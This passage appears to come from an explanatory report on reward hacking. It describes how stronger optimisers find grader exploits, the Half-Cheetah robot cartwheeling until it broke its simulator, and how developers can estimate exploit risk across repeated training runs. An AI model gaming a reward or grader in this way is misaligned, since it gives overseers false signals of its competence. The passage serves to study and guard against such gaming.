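Two tenfold improvements in the search take the total probability from negligible to more than half. The change can also be abrupt. Skalse and colleagues cite Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers had used as a test for years. A better optimiser found a way to make the robot cartwheel, which scored so much higher than before that it broke the simulator.

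But better optimisers don't make every exploit more likely, because more capable models also solve more problems honestly. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, an exploit gained little when honest answers already earned the reward. Some limits on exploits also last longer than others. A developer can hold the number of training steps fixed, and a long random secret will keep protecting a grader from guessing. However, if the current model can't use an exploit only because it doesn't understand the grader, its successor may be able to.

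A developer who relies on training not reaching an exploit has to check this again for each new model, which takes many training runs. If a training set-up has produced no exploits in 300 independent runs, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance of one in the next run is below 1 per cent. This assumes that somebody would have noticed any exploit, and it applies only to runs with the same model, grader and settings.
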